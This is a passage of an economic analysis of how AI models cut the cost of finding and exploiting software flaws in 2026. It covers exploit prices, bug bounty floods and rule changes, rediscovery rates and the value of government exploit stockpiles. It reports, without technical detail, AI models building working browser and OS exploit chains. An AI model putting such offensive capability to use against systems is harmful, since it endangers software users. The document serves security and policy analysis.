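Still, attackers sometimes do start with a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from just a rumor, "knowing roughly what it was about". Xint's result is therefore a fairly good guide to how much a leaked hint is worth, but a poor guide to the cost of discovering a flaw without one.

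Patches are the most common hint about where a flaw is. Anyday Security gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the public advisory and the patch for flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, and published the results in *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026). (A PoC, or proof of concept, is code that demonstrates a flaw.) The median cost was $25.42 and the lowest was $6.36. The model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 flaws, and 80% of the working exploits it built had no public equivalent.

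"At least a crash" is a low bar, though, and the 200 include results well short of an exploit. The announcement gives the number of flaws tested only as "hundreds", which isn't precise enough to calculate a success rate or the cost of failures. Anyday Security also sells a service based on these exploits. Even allowing generously for these limitations, $25 per attempt is cheap enough to try on every important patch. Because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, no AI company can stop a customer from using it.

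For simple flaws in small programs, the cost drops to cents. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested a system on packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The total model bill averaged five cents per valid exploit. The flaws were of well-known types, and each package was small enough for a model to read at once.

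Few of these figures include labor. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes an exception, a test by Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron. He used Claude Opus to build a working chain against the outdated version of Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, inside the chat app Discord. This took $2,283 in model charges and about 20 hours of his guidance. At $100 to $250 an hour, his time was worth $2,000 to $5,000, so the model charges were only about a third to a half of the total cost.

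That labor is shrinking too. Three months later, Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reported that a newer public model had needed only "limited nudges" to write an exploit for a recent version of Chrome. The exploit took over the part of the browser that displays pages, which is the first stage of a chain.

### A Chrome chain in six days

XBOW's exploit chain is the strongest evidence on cost because it combined three previously unknown flaws, worked against current software and met an outside buyer's standard. It escaped both of the sandboxes that Chrome puts around a web page and ran code on Windows. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that, before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain.

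Very roughly, four people working for six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months, would cost between $384,000 and $1.44 million at 160 hours a month and the same $100–250 an hour. One researcher, Dolan-Gavitt, built the winning chain with the AI agents. Six 12-hour days at those rates would add $7,200–18,000 to the $40,000 in AI charges, for a total of about $47,000–58,000. The cost would then have fallen by a factor of roughly eight to 25.

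However, the six days came after months of other work. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. If four people worked on it full time, their labor alone cost $128,000 to $320,000, several times as much as the six-day run. A newcomer would have to pay a similar amount first. Someone with only three flaws would also have been left without a chain, because Google turned out to know about one of them already, but XBOW had backups ready and swapped in a replacement.

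People also made many of the decisions. According to The Hacker News, the agents searched the code, tested ideas and drafted the exploits, while the researchers chose targets, challenged results and decided which pieces to join. That division of work fits a result from the same month, reported in ThreatCluster's *AI Models Exploit Chrome V8 with High Success Rate* (2026), that leading models succeeded against V8 73% of the time but never escaped the sandbox. The figures come from David Brumley, who helped create the V8 test that Cheng and colleagues used. However, Carlini and colleagues report that a browser exploit by Mythos Preview escaped the browser's sandboxes, so sandboxes don't always stop AI models.

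Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a comparable job that took much longer. Its chain of five Chrome flaws took three months of part-time work, ending in June 2026, with AI doing most of it. Google paid $117,000 in rewards. XBOW worked full time, had practice and used a later model, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model. The August figures are probably already too high for anyone starting now. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW used, couldn't solve AISI's Zero Energy range, but its successors have since solved it every time.

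### Three forecasts for prices

Even if production costs keep falling, exploit prices will collapse across the market only if supply outgrows demand. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, with exploit development becoming "increasingly commoditized". They were writing about how much expertise an attacker needs, not about prices. IT Brief UK argues that the shorter life of secret flaws also points to lower prices.

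In the second forecast, which Pesoli and colleagues expect, suspected flaws are cheap and finished chains are expensive. Legal reward programs would absorb more of the ordinary flaws, while governments and brokers would keep paying for reliability and exclusive use. XBOW's result is a problem for this forecast because the cost of producing a full chain fell too. If chains stay expensive, it will have to be for a reason other than the labor of building them, such as the cost of upkeep or the difficulty of finding a trustworthy seller.

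The third forecast is that the best exploits will cost even more. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that everyone who asks the same public model the same question gets the same flaws, so those flaws are worth almost nothing, while the flaws that shared models miss become more valuable. As evidence, Vlcek cites the rise in top broker prices from $1.5 million in 2016 to $7–9 million today, and the fact that different analysis tools find largely different flaws in the same code.

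The price series is much weaker evidence than it looks. Crowdfense was already advertising $9 million in 2024, well before models could write serious exploits, so the rise can't show how the market responds to them. The prices are also advertised maximums. Vlcek has a commercial interest here too, because Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells a service that finds what other tools miss. The point about different tools is stronger and is a real problem for the collapse forecast. If searches with different models and methods keep turning up different flaws, an exclusive find can stay exclusive for a while even though searching costs little.

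d'Antoine doubts that there will be a steady trend at all. Depending on the product, the season and which open models are available, the market for AI-era exploits could swing quickly between glut and shortage.

| Forecast | Ordinary flaws and n-day exploits | Reliable full chains |
|---|---|---|
| General collapse | Fall | Fall |
| Split | Fall | Hold their price |
| Rising premium | Fall | Rise |

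All three forecasts predict that ordinary flaws will get cheaper, so the results from Xint, Anyday Security and the Node.js system don't favor one over the others. Only the prices of reliable exploit chains can show which forecast is right.

The ideal evidence would be what one buyer paid for the same kind of exploit chain before and after the spring of 2026, and how long each chain lasted. Lifespan matters because access can become more expensive even as chains get cheaper. Suppose a chain costs $2 million and works for ten months, so the buyer pays $200,000 per month of access. If heavier searching for flaws cuts its life to four months and the price drops to $1 million, access costs $250,000 a month, and an intelligence agency's budget buys less of it even though the price of a chain has halved.

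### What prices have done in 2026

No public record from 2026 shows what a government or broker paid for a reliable phone or browser chain. The clearest price signals come from Google. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google had quadrupled its base rewards for memory-safety flaws in Chrome after earlier cuts. A buyer that expected such flaws to become nearly free would be unlikely to do this. But Google sets its rewards partly to steer researchers toward the work it wants done, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean that the flaws have become scarcer.

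Google's reward for full chains may turn out to be more informative. XBOW won $250,000 in the first award under rules Google introduced in April, and Google pays at most four a year, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026). If chains become easy to make, researchers should claim all four awards almost as soon as they become available, and Google will have reason to cut the amount. One award in about six months suggests that chains were still hard to make, or that people who had them found better buyers.

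Although exploits have become cheaper to produce, TrendAI's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* finds renewed interest in old ones among cybercriminals. If anyone could turn a patch into a dependable exploit for $25, criminals would seem to have little reason to pay others for one. Perhaps many buyers can't yet do this themselves, or the cheap exploits aren't dependable. Or cheaper attacks may be increasing demand for exploits. zkSecurity, an audit firm, reports a rapid increase in attacks on smaller projects as the cost of finding and exploiting bugs falls.

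The split forecast fits 2026 best of the three, mainly because ordinary flaws became very cheap to find and exploit while full chains still took skilled people to finish. This judgment is more about costs than prices, and XBOW's six days make it look less durable than in the spring. The collapse forecast has hardly had time to fail, since Cheng and colleagues' six-to-twelve-month window opened only in late November.

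## Bug bounties when reports are cheap

A broker and a software maker may pay for the same flaw, but the broker buys the use of it and needs it to stay unfixed, while the maker buys a report and the researcher's silence until the fix is out. Apple, for example, pays only for the first complete report of an issue, and pays nothing to anyone who publishes the details before the fix. An exploit sent to a maker doesn't have to be stealthy or survive the next update, so the researcher doesn't have to maintain it.

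A broker stops paying installments when the software's maker fixes the flaw, whereas Apple usually decides the reward after fixing it. The bounty hunter's main risk is that somebody else reports the flaw first. Their legal risk is low because they deal openly with the software's maker, while a broker's supplier may not know who the customer is.

Bounties usually pay less. The table's figures for the maker's rewards come from MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Help Net Security and SecurityWeek.

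| Target | Maker's top reward, 2026 | Crowdfense's advertised offer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | $5–7 million |
| Android | $1.5 million (Google's Pixel phones) | Up to $5 million |
| Chrome | $250,000 | $2–3 million |

The products don't match exactly, and the brokers' figures are maximums. If we ignore both problems and assume a broker pays either $2 million or nothing, a researcher with a finished Chrome chain should take Google's $250,000 unless the chance of the broker paying is better than one in eight. Crowdfense deploys at most one submission in twenty, though a finished chain should have much better odds than the average submission.

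### Do higher rewards draw flaws away from brokers?

The research gives little reason to think that makers can simply outbid brokers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reviews several studies. Using more than 3,800 program-months of data from HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programs, Sridhar and Ng estimated that higher rewards increase the supply of reports only a little. They took this to mean that researchers work mainly for things other than money. Allodi found that exploit prices in underground markets are about the same as legal bounties or higher.

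Higher rewards could still hurt attackers even if none of them switch to reporting flaws. In a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, researchers and attackers race for the same severe flaws, and a bigger reward makes researchers search harder, so they find more of the flaws first. But Atefi and colleagues found that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from the ones bounty hunters report, so part of any increase may pay for reports of flaws that attackers would never have used. The HackerOne data also end around 2020, before AI models could do any of this work.

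### Why bad reports pay

Suppose a software maker offers $5,000 for a valid flaw and a report has a 2% chance of acceptance. The report is worth $100 on average to its sender, so it is not worth $1,000 of skilled time. But if a model can produce it for $10, sending it earns $90 on average. The maker gets 50 reports for every valid one. At $150 to check each, it spends $7,500 on checking per valid flaw, more than the reward.

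It can get much worse, because sending a report is profitable whenever the reward multiplied by the chance of acceptance exceeds the sender's cost.

| Sender's cost per report | Lowest chance of acceptance at which sending pays | Maker's checking cost per valid flaw at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | $750 |
| $100 | 2% | $7,500 |
| $10 | 0.2% | $75,000 |

When a report took $1,000 of work, people had reason to send only those with at least a one-in-five chance of acceptance. This filtered out weaker reports at no expense to the software maker. Raising the reward to attract better researchers also makes it worthwhile to send reports that are less likely to be accepted.

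The $150 is realistic for curl, the code library in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that three or four members of the security team look at each report, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. Three people for half an hour at $100 an hour comes to $150. Obvious rubbish takes only minutes to dismiss, so the reports that are expensive to review are the long, plausible ones, which language models are good at writing.

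### What happened at curl

curl's bounty began in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which researchers received over $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In earlier years more than 15% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, so the team was spending at least 30 hours on reports for each real flaw. curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

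The flood of reports stopped at first, as the arithmetic predicts, but then resumed without any reward. Stenberg's *The pressure* puts the new rate at more than one report a day, double that of 2025, and describes the quality as far higher than ever. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives a confirmed rate of about 15–16%. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in almost seven years of the bounty.

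So the reward can't explain the good reports of 2026, and it may not explain the bad ones of 2025. Stenberg suspects that money drew the bad reports, but HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise in bad reports in 2025 at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties.

Good reports also create more work than bad ones once they have been checked, because each valid flaw needs a fix, a test and a public advisory. The checking itself costs about $1,000 per valid flaw at a 15% confirmed rate. Since 26 October 2026, curl has told researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help, so it no longer wants the secrecy that a bounty buys for these flaws. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to use them.

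### New prices and new rules

Google raised its spending before it changed its prices. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in rewards to over 700 researchers, an increase of more than 40% on 2024. At four invitation-only events in 2025, researchers filed about 384 reports and earned about $2.9 million, or roughly $7,700 per report, compared with $100 for the report in the flood example. Choosing who may take part evidently makes a large difference to quality, although Google also chose the targets.

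SecurityWeek reported that in spring 2026 Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut many Chrome rewards, some to a tenth of their previous value. Google also phased out bonuses for two kinds of Chrome flaw after a surge in AI-driven submissions, but still expected to pay out more in total than in 2025. A tenfold cut discourages bad reports. If a report costs $10 to produce, cutting the reward from $5,000 to $500 raises the chance of acceptance needed to break even from 0.2% to 2%. But the cut also lowers the pay of people who find real flaws. In October, Google partly reversed the cuts for memory-safety flaws, which suggests it had cut too far.

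Apple kept its bounty running in 2026, although d'Antoine wrote that the company had paused it. In June it capped the number of reports a researcher can have open and added a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Those who repeatedly send AI findings without validating them can be shut out for 180 days.

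The cap blocked at least one serious report. Bynario, a seven-person startup where two of the three *Bugonomics* authors work, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS flaws in three weeks, but it reached the cap after five reports. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) reports that the findings included an exploit worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple contacted Bynario after the *Financial Times* asked about the case.

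Bounty platforms and the programs they host also tightened their rules. Bugcrowd reported a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks. Oyama and colleagues list these changes, among others:

| Platform or program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | Permanent bans for sending low-effort reports in bulk |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | No reports from newcomers without a track record |
| GitHub | A working demonstration of every reported flaw |
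| Immunefi | One report a day until the researcher's first paid report |
| Cantina | A deposit for each report, which spammers lose |

The HackerOne rule is the Node.js project's own and doesn't apply across the platform.

In the flood example, if senders had to put down a $100 deposit and lost it on rejection, a report that costs $10 to produce and has a 2% chance of acceptance would lose its sender $8 on average. A researcher who spends $1,000 on a report with a 50% chance of acceptance would still expect a profit of $1,450, down from $1,500. Stenberg rejected charging for reports at curl because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

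### When the rules hurt the maker

Oyama and colleagues ask whether such rules benefit the makers they are meant to protect. They add two burdens to the Gal-Or model of the race between researchers and attackers. *Friction* is what a researcher must put in to take part, such as a deposit or the time needed to prove a flaw. Researchers join until the expected payoff only just covers the friction, so more friction means fewer researchers. Friction doesn't affect attackers, because they never use the platform. *Triage* is the maker's work in handling reports, which the model assumes grows with the researchers' total search effort.

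The maker's cost is then

K × (m × a × D + n × r × B) + β × n × w

K is the chance that a severe flaw remains in the software at release. Each of m attackers has a chance a of finding it first, and D is the damage if one does. Each of n researchers puts in search effort w and has a chance r of finding it first, for a reward of B. The triage cost per unit of effort is β.

In the main example, more friction cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9 while the reward stays the same. The costs are in the model's own units.

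| Triage burden (β) | Cost, low friction | Cost, high friction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

With fewer researchers looking for bugs, attackers find them first more often, and the added damage is the same whatever the triage burden. The saving on triage grows with the burden and offsets the added damage when the burden is about 0.21. Below that, the maker spends less on rewards and triage, but its added losses to attackers are larger than the saving. The break-even point rises with the damage an attack would do, so the rules are most likely to hurt the makers that an attack would damage most. In the main example, a maker that can adjust its reward freely never gains from friction, because it can reduce the number of researchers by paying less.

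The model's most serious weakness is that it leaves out worthless reports, which the rules are meant to reduce. It also assumes that researchers and attackers hunt for the same flaws, and its numbers are illustrative. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' gain to more plausible levels, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, so friction helps over a wider range. The model is good evidence that rules can backfire, but not that the 2026 rules have done so.

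A rule has certainly helped if it saves more on rewards and triage than the damage from one attack multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. A maker that saves $200,000 and loses two such reports is better off if an attack would cost it less than $100,000. If an attack would cost more, the rule may or may not have helped.

### Paying for proof, or searching in-house

Once anyone can report a suspected bug for a few dollars, software makers should pay for proof and repairs instead of suspicions. Most of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Google now pays more for reports that include a suggested patch, according to CyberMaterial. Apple requires a working exploit for its full rewards. For some kinds of attack, it also plants a *target flag*, a piece of data that a researcher can reach only by breaking in. Capturing one speeds up payment, and Apple will process such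 a report even from someone it has paused.

Flags are a better filter than deposits or caps because they exclude bad reports without excluding unknown researchers. They don't exist for every kind of flaw, though, and demands for proof can leave valid reports unpaid. Oyama and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a security firm that earned nothing for reporting leaked private keys because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

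Software makers can also search for bugs themselves. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mythos Preview identified 271 of the bugs Mozilla fixed for Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity. According to TechSpot, Chrome's two latest versions as of August 2026 together fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 releases combined. When a maker finds a flaw first, outside researchers can no longer earn a reward for it.

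A software maker doesn't need its own model to search its code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic scans curl for free, and in November it sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities, many with a suggested patch. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards. In September the same service had found one of the worst flaws in curl for years. curl's volunteers still do the checking and much of the repair.

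### Do researchers turn to brokers?

Lower rewards and tighter rules could push researchers toward brokers, but there is little evidence that they have. The people most affected usually have nothing a broker would want. Crowdfense discards weak submissions, which would include unproven suspicions and minor bugs.

curl's experience points the same way. Skilled people kept reporting flaws after the money stopped. However, few of them can have depended on it, since the top earner had made $29,620 in about five and a half years. Bynario had a more valuable exploit and took its complaint to a newspaper rather than the exploit to a broker, but it is a security company that gains from publicity. d'Antoine's argument that lone sellers are no longer viable also suggests that a bounty hunter would struggle to switch, unless a firm hired them.

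Google's Chrome cuts are a harder case because Chrome researchers do have flaws they could sell to brokers, and a smaller legal reward makes a broker's offer more attractive. If many researchers had switched to brokers, Google should have received fewer valid reports of serious Chrome flaws between the spring cuts and October. The partial reversal is consistent with such a drop, but Google could also have raised the rewards to get more flaws fixed before attackers found them.

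## How long a secret flaw lasts and what a stockpile is worth

An intelligence agency may already secretly hold a flaw that someone else reports to the software's maker. When the maker fixes the flaw, the agency loses its exploit. Security researchers call it *rediscovery* when someone independently finds a flaw that another party already holds. How often this happens largely determines how long an exploit lasts, what it is worth, and whether it makes sense to keep a *stockpile* of undisclosed exploits for later use.

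### Two measurements from 2017

The best data on secret exploits come from a private group that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calls BUSBY to hide its identity. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes the group as a proxy for a nation-state. RAND studied 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016, for products from 64 vendors, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

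Many of the flaws RAND studied hadn't become public, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Averaging only the finished lifetimes would have made exploits look shorter-lived than they were, so RAND used Kaplan-Meier analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive. RAND estimated that the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years.

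To measure rediscovery, RAND split the 14-year period into intervals. At the end of each one, it counted and removed the secret flaws that other people had found and disclosed, then carried the rest forward. The median loss was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. With all 14 years as a single interval, the loss was 40%.

An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 14.5% a year, well above the median rediscovery rate of 5.7%. Part of the gap probably arises because a median is less affected by unusually bad years. Exploits can also die without anyone rediscovering the flaw, for example when the software's maker rewrites the code for other reasons.

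Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises the deeper problem that RAND could count only public disclosures. If BUSBY and a foreign agency both held a flaw and kept quiet, RAND would have recorded no rediscovery. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the exploit seller Logan Brown reported much shorter lives, averaging about a year and ranging from one month to three years. Brown's firm, Exodus Intelligence, sold zero-days to defenders as well as attackers, so more people may have known about its flaws.

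In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery. Of the more than 2,600 flaws they collected, almost all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had been reported by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only two of the 57 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL had more than one finder.

These are revised figures. The first version, from July 2017, gave rates about three points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's automated testing had generated. Herr and colleagues also suggested in that version that flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they removed that section from the revision.

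The gap between the two studies is wider than it looks from the annual figures. Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports only until a flaw became public, because after that there is little reason to report it again. Even so, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome came within a month of the first report. This means more than 6% of Chrome flaws were rediscovered within one month, compared with RAND's 0.87% within three months.

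The studies most likely differ because they sampled different flaws. Herr and colleagues counted flaws in products that many people search at once, often with the same tools, and a flaw that one bug hunter finds is often easy for another to find. BUSBY's flaws were in a much wider range of products, and a professional group had chosen to exploit them. So RAND's figure is the better guide to a professional stockpile, at least before AI. AI models could make the flaws in such a stockpile as easy to find as those found by bug hunters.

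A 2017 leak allows a rough check. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Attackers had already used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues note that this gives a rate of 20%, but warn against relying on it because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent.

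### What a longer life is worth

Suppose an exploit is worth u a year to its owner while it works, and the owner loses it at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still works after t years is e^(−λt). The owner also values later benefits less, at a discount rate r, which multiplies a benefit t years away by e^(−rt). Adding up u × e^(−(r + λ)t) over all future time gives the exploit's present value:

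V = u / (r + λ)

With a constant rate of loss, the average life is 1/λ. The table takes u as $1 million a year and r as 10%.

| Average life | Yearly loss rate (λ) | Value (V) | Chance it still works after two years | New exploits a year to keep 20 working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.145 | $4.1 million | 75% | 3 |
| 1 year | 1 | $0.9 million | 14% | 20 |
| 6 months | 2 | $0.48 million | 2% | 40 |
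| 3 months | 4 | $0.24 million | 0.03% | 80 |

The last two columns matter most for a stockpile. At the old rate, an agency could save an exploit for a crisis two years away and expect it to work three times out of four. At the three-month rate, the exploit would almost certainly have stopped working by then, and the agency would have to replace its whole stock four times a year.

Cheaper production may not make up for shorter exploit lives. If exploits last three months instead of 6.9 years, they need replacing about 28 times as often. XBOW's six-day Chrome run suggested that the cost of building a chain had fallen by a factor of roughly eight to 25. If so, keeping 20 exploits working would cost between 1.1 and 3.5 times as much as before. This comparison applies to products whose flaws used to last for years. It overstates the change for phones, whose exploits already lasted only three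 to six months by Zapparoli Manzoni's estimate from before AI.

The constant loss rate is an approximation that RAND also used, since its 6.9-year figure is the area under a fitted exponential curve. BUSBY lost a quarter of its exploits in a year and a half, compared with about two years on that curve. Losses also come in batches when a maker cleans up a whole product at once.

Using one average lifetime for a mixed stock causes a larger error. Suppose half of an agency's exploits last a month on average and the other half last ten years. The average life is about five years, so the formula values each exploit at $3.4 million. Valued separately, the short-lived ones are worth about $80,000 each and the long-lived ones $5 million, for an average of $2.5 million. A buyer who can't tell which kind is on offer and relies on the average life would overpay by about a third.

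### When models search the same places

Suppose two parties each find 100 of a program's 1,000 flaws. If both search at random, each flaw the first party finds has a 10% chance of being among the second party's, so they share about 10. If both use similar models that lead them to the same 200 flaws, each finds half of those 200, and they share about 50. Each party still finds only 100 flaws, but the chance that the other also holds any given one has risen from 10% to 50%.

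AISLE, Vlcek's company, has measured how much the flaws found by different models overlap. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI system had found in eight open-source projects and had ten cheap models search for them, four times each. The best model found 65 (68%), and the average across models was about 54%. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found another 11.

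If the models had succeeded and failed independently, at the rates each achieved, we would expect fewer than one flaw in the set to be found by all ten and fewer than one to be missed by all ten. So the models overlap heavily in what they find and what they miss. One search by each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, only slightly more than the 65 from four searches by the best model alone.

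Simecek and colleagues gave the models the files that contained the flaws, whereas a real searcher would have to identify those files first. An AI had also already found all of the flaws, so the test can't measure how often models find the flaws that people find. Results also vary by chance, so two users of the same model will still get different lists. A single search found only about 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four searches.

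Open-source maintainers have seen different people report the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says reports to the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Every day the list now receives reports of the same bug from two different people, "something that never happened before". At the software company Red Hat, Lang (2026) saw independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a fix.

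Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. This is the closest measure to the one Herr and colleagues used, and it is well above their 12.7%. But it is one developer's impression of one project, and it isn't limited to severe flaws.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of public vulnerability records, describes a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

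All this evidence concerns people who report flaws, and nobody outside the agencies can compare those reports with a secret stockpile. The nearest public figure comes from the security firm VulnCheck. According to CyberScoop, it identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help in the first half of 2026 and knew of attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. The share that attackers held in secret could be lower, because some of the attacks may have begun only after the flaw became public, or higher, because careful spies may have used others without anyone noticing.

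A stockpile's owner also can't tell which of its flaws software makers already know about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* covers Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. It reports that the project had produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published vulnerability records. Many of the others may be minor or wrong, but an agency can't check whether they include a flaw it holds.

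The most worrying result for anyone with an old stockpile comes from Lbath and colleagues, who found that people reported severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025. If the chance of losing a secret flaw rose in the same proportion, RAND's 5.7% a year would become roughly 30–48%, and rediscovery alone would end the average exploit's life in one and a half to three years. The exploit in the example above would then be worth about $1.3–2.2 million instead of $4.1 million.

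That estimate depends on secret flaws being similar to the old ones people are now reporting. The data are also uneven, because Lbath and colleagues could date the flaw for most Linux kernel records but only 2–3% of the others. Still, the estimate suggests that old exploits have lost much of their value, though not that all of them now last only three months.

### Half-days and the flaws that last

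d'Antoine argues that lives will be shortest in the most valuable products. AI companies have hired many of the best offensive researchers and are training models with their expertise, naturally on the popular software those researchers know best. A flaw in such software is a half-day, worth as much as any other zero-day but only briefly. d'Antoine offers no measured lifetimes in support.

The half-day argument also implies that buyers will pay twice for the same flaw. In the example of the 1,000 flaws, an agency that bought everything from both parties would get about 190 different flaws if the parties searched at random, but only 150 if their models steered them to the same 200.

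Exploit chains fail soonest because losing any one link breaks the whole chain, so the links' loss rates add up. If three links each last 18 months on average, the chain lasts six months on average. An owner with spare links can repair a broken chain, as XBOW did with its Chrome chain, so spare links may keep their value better than a finished chain.

There are good reasons to expect some flaws to last much longer. Pesoli and colleagues point out that earlier tools, such as *fuzzing* (feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until it crashes), made some flaws easy to find without ending the trade in expensive ones, because turning a crash into a reliable exploit takes much more work. That argument applies better to an exploit's price than to its lifespan, because a maker who finds the flaw can fix it without knowing how to exploit it.

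Unusual flaws are safer to stockpile. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed in the AISLE test were in C code, and much of the software that runs operating systems and network equipment is also written in C. The test used cheap models, so a frontier model would probably find some of the 11, and an agency can't know in advance which flaws the next model will miss.

Closed software gives weaker protection than it seems to, because its maker can still read the source code. Lbath and colleagues found that vulnerability records issued by makers for their own products rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while those from third parties such as bounty programs rose 1.6-fold. Microsoft and Oracle were among the six organizations responsible for two-thirds of the overall increase. In RAND's older data, Ablon found no statistically significant link between a flaw's characteristics and how long it lasts, probably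 because there were too few cases, so those data don't settle the matter.

Flaws should last longest in products whose makers rarely look for or patch them. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* (Tierney, Wilson and colleagues) used public records up to August 2022 to estimate how long flaws in different kinds of product had stayed usable.

| Product | Flaws | Median usable life | Average usable life |
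|---|---|---|---|
| Home routers and similar devices | 8 | 1,169 days | 1,078 days |
| Business networks and email servers | 10 | 510 days | 1,115 days |
| Phones | 20 | 91 days | 132 days |
| Desktop software and browsers | 98 | 63 days | 126 days |

These figures measure something different from RAND's 6.9 years. Tierney and colleagues counted from the last major release before someone discovered the flaw, because they rarely knew when the flaw first appeared. Their data also include only flaws that somebody had caught and patched, which leaves out those that have stayed secret. The infrastructure rows rest on very few cases, but the gap between routers and browsers is so large that it probably reflects a real difference.

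A flaw can also remain usable after it is rediscovered, because someone still has to fix it. In a sample of the Zero Day Initiative's advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Makers outside the finder's organization had fixed only 5–26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Lifespans as short as three months are therefore most plausible for products like Chrome, where Google took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system.

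### How many exploits governments hold

Governments don't publish the size of their stockpiles, so public estimates are indirect. BUSBY's 207 exploits over 14 years come to about 15 a year. If they arrived evenly and lasted 6.9 years on average, the group would have had about 90 working exploits at the end of that period.

The US Marine Corps' requirement is much smaller. Tierney and colleagues modeled a program that would always have at least five working cyber weapons and aim for ten, counting both exploits and the software they deliver as weapons. They estimated that the program would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, assuming it developed 100 weapons in that time, three-quarters of them exploits. But 100 weren't enough when they assumed that each weapon lasted only until the product's next minor update, which phones get every 20 days on average.

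These figures suggest that one organization might hold between a handful and about a hundred working exploits. Neither figure comes from an agency's inventory, so a large intelligence service could hold many more. Errata Security's *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017) objects to the word "stockpile", calling it an activists' term and noting that it ordinarily means a large reserve kept for a time of shortage. The Marine Corps requirement looks more like a small working set than a reserve.

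### Storing exploits or making them on demand

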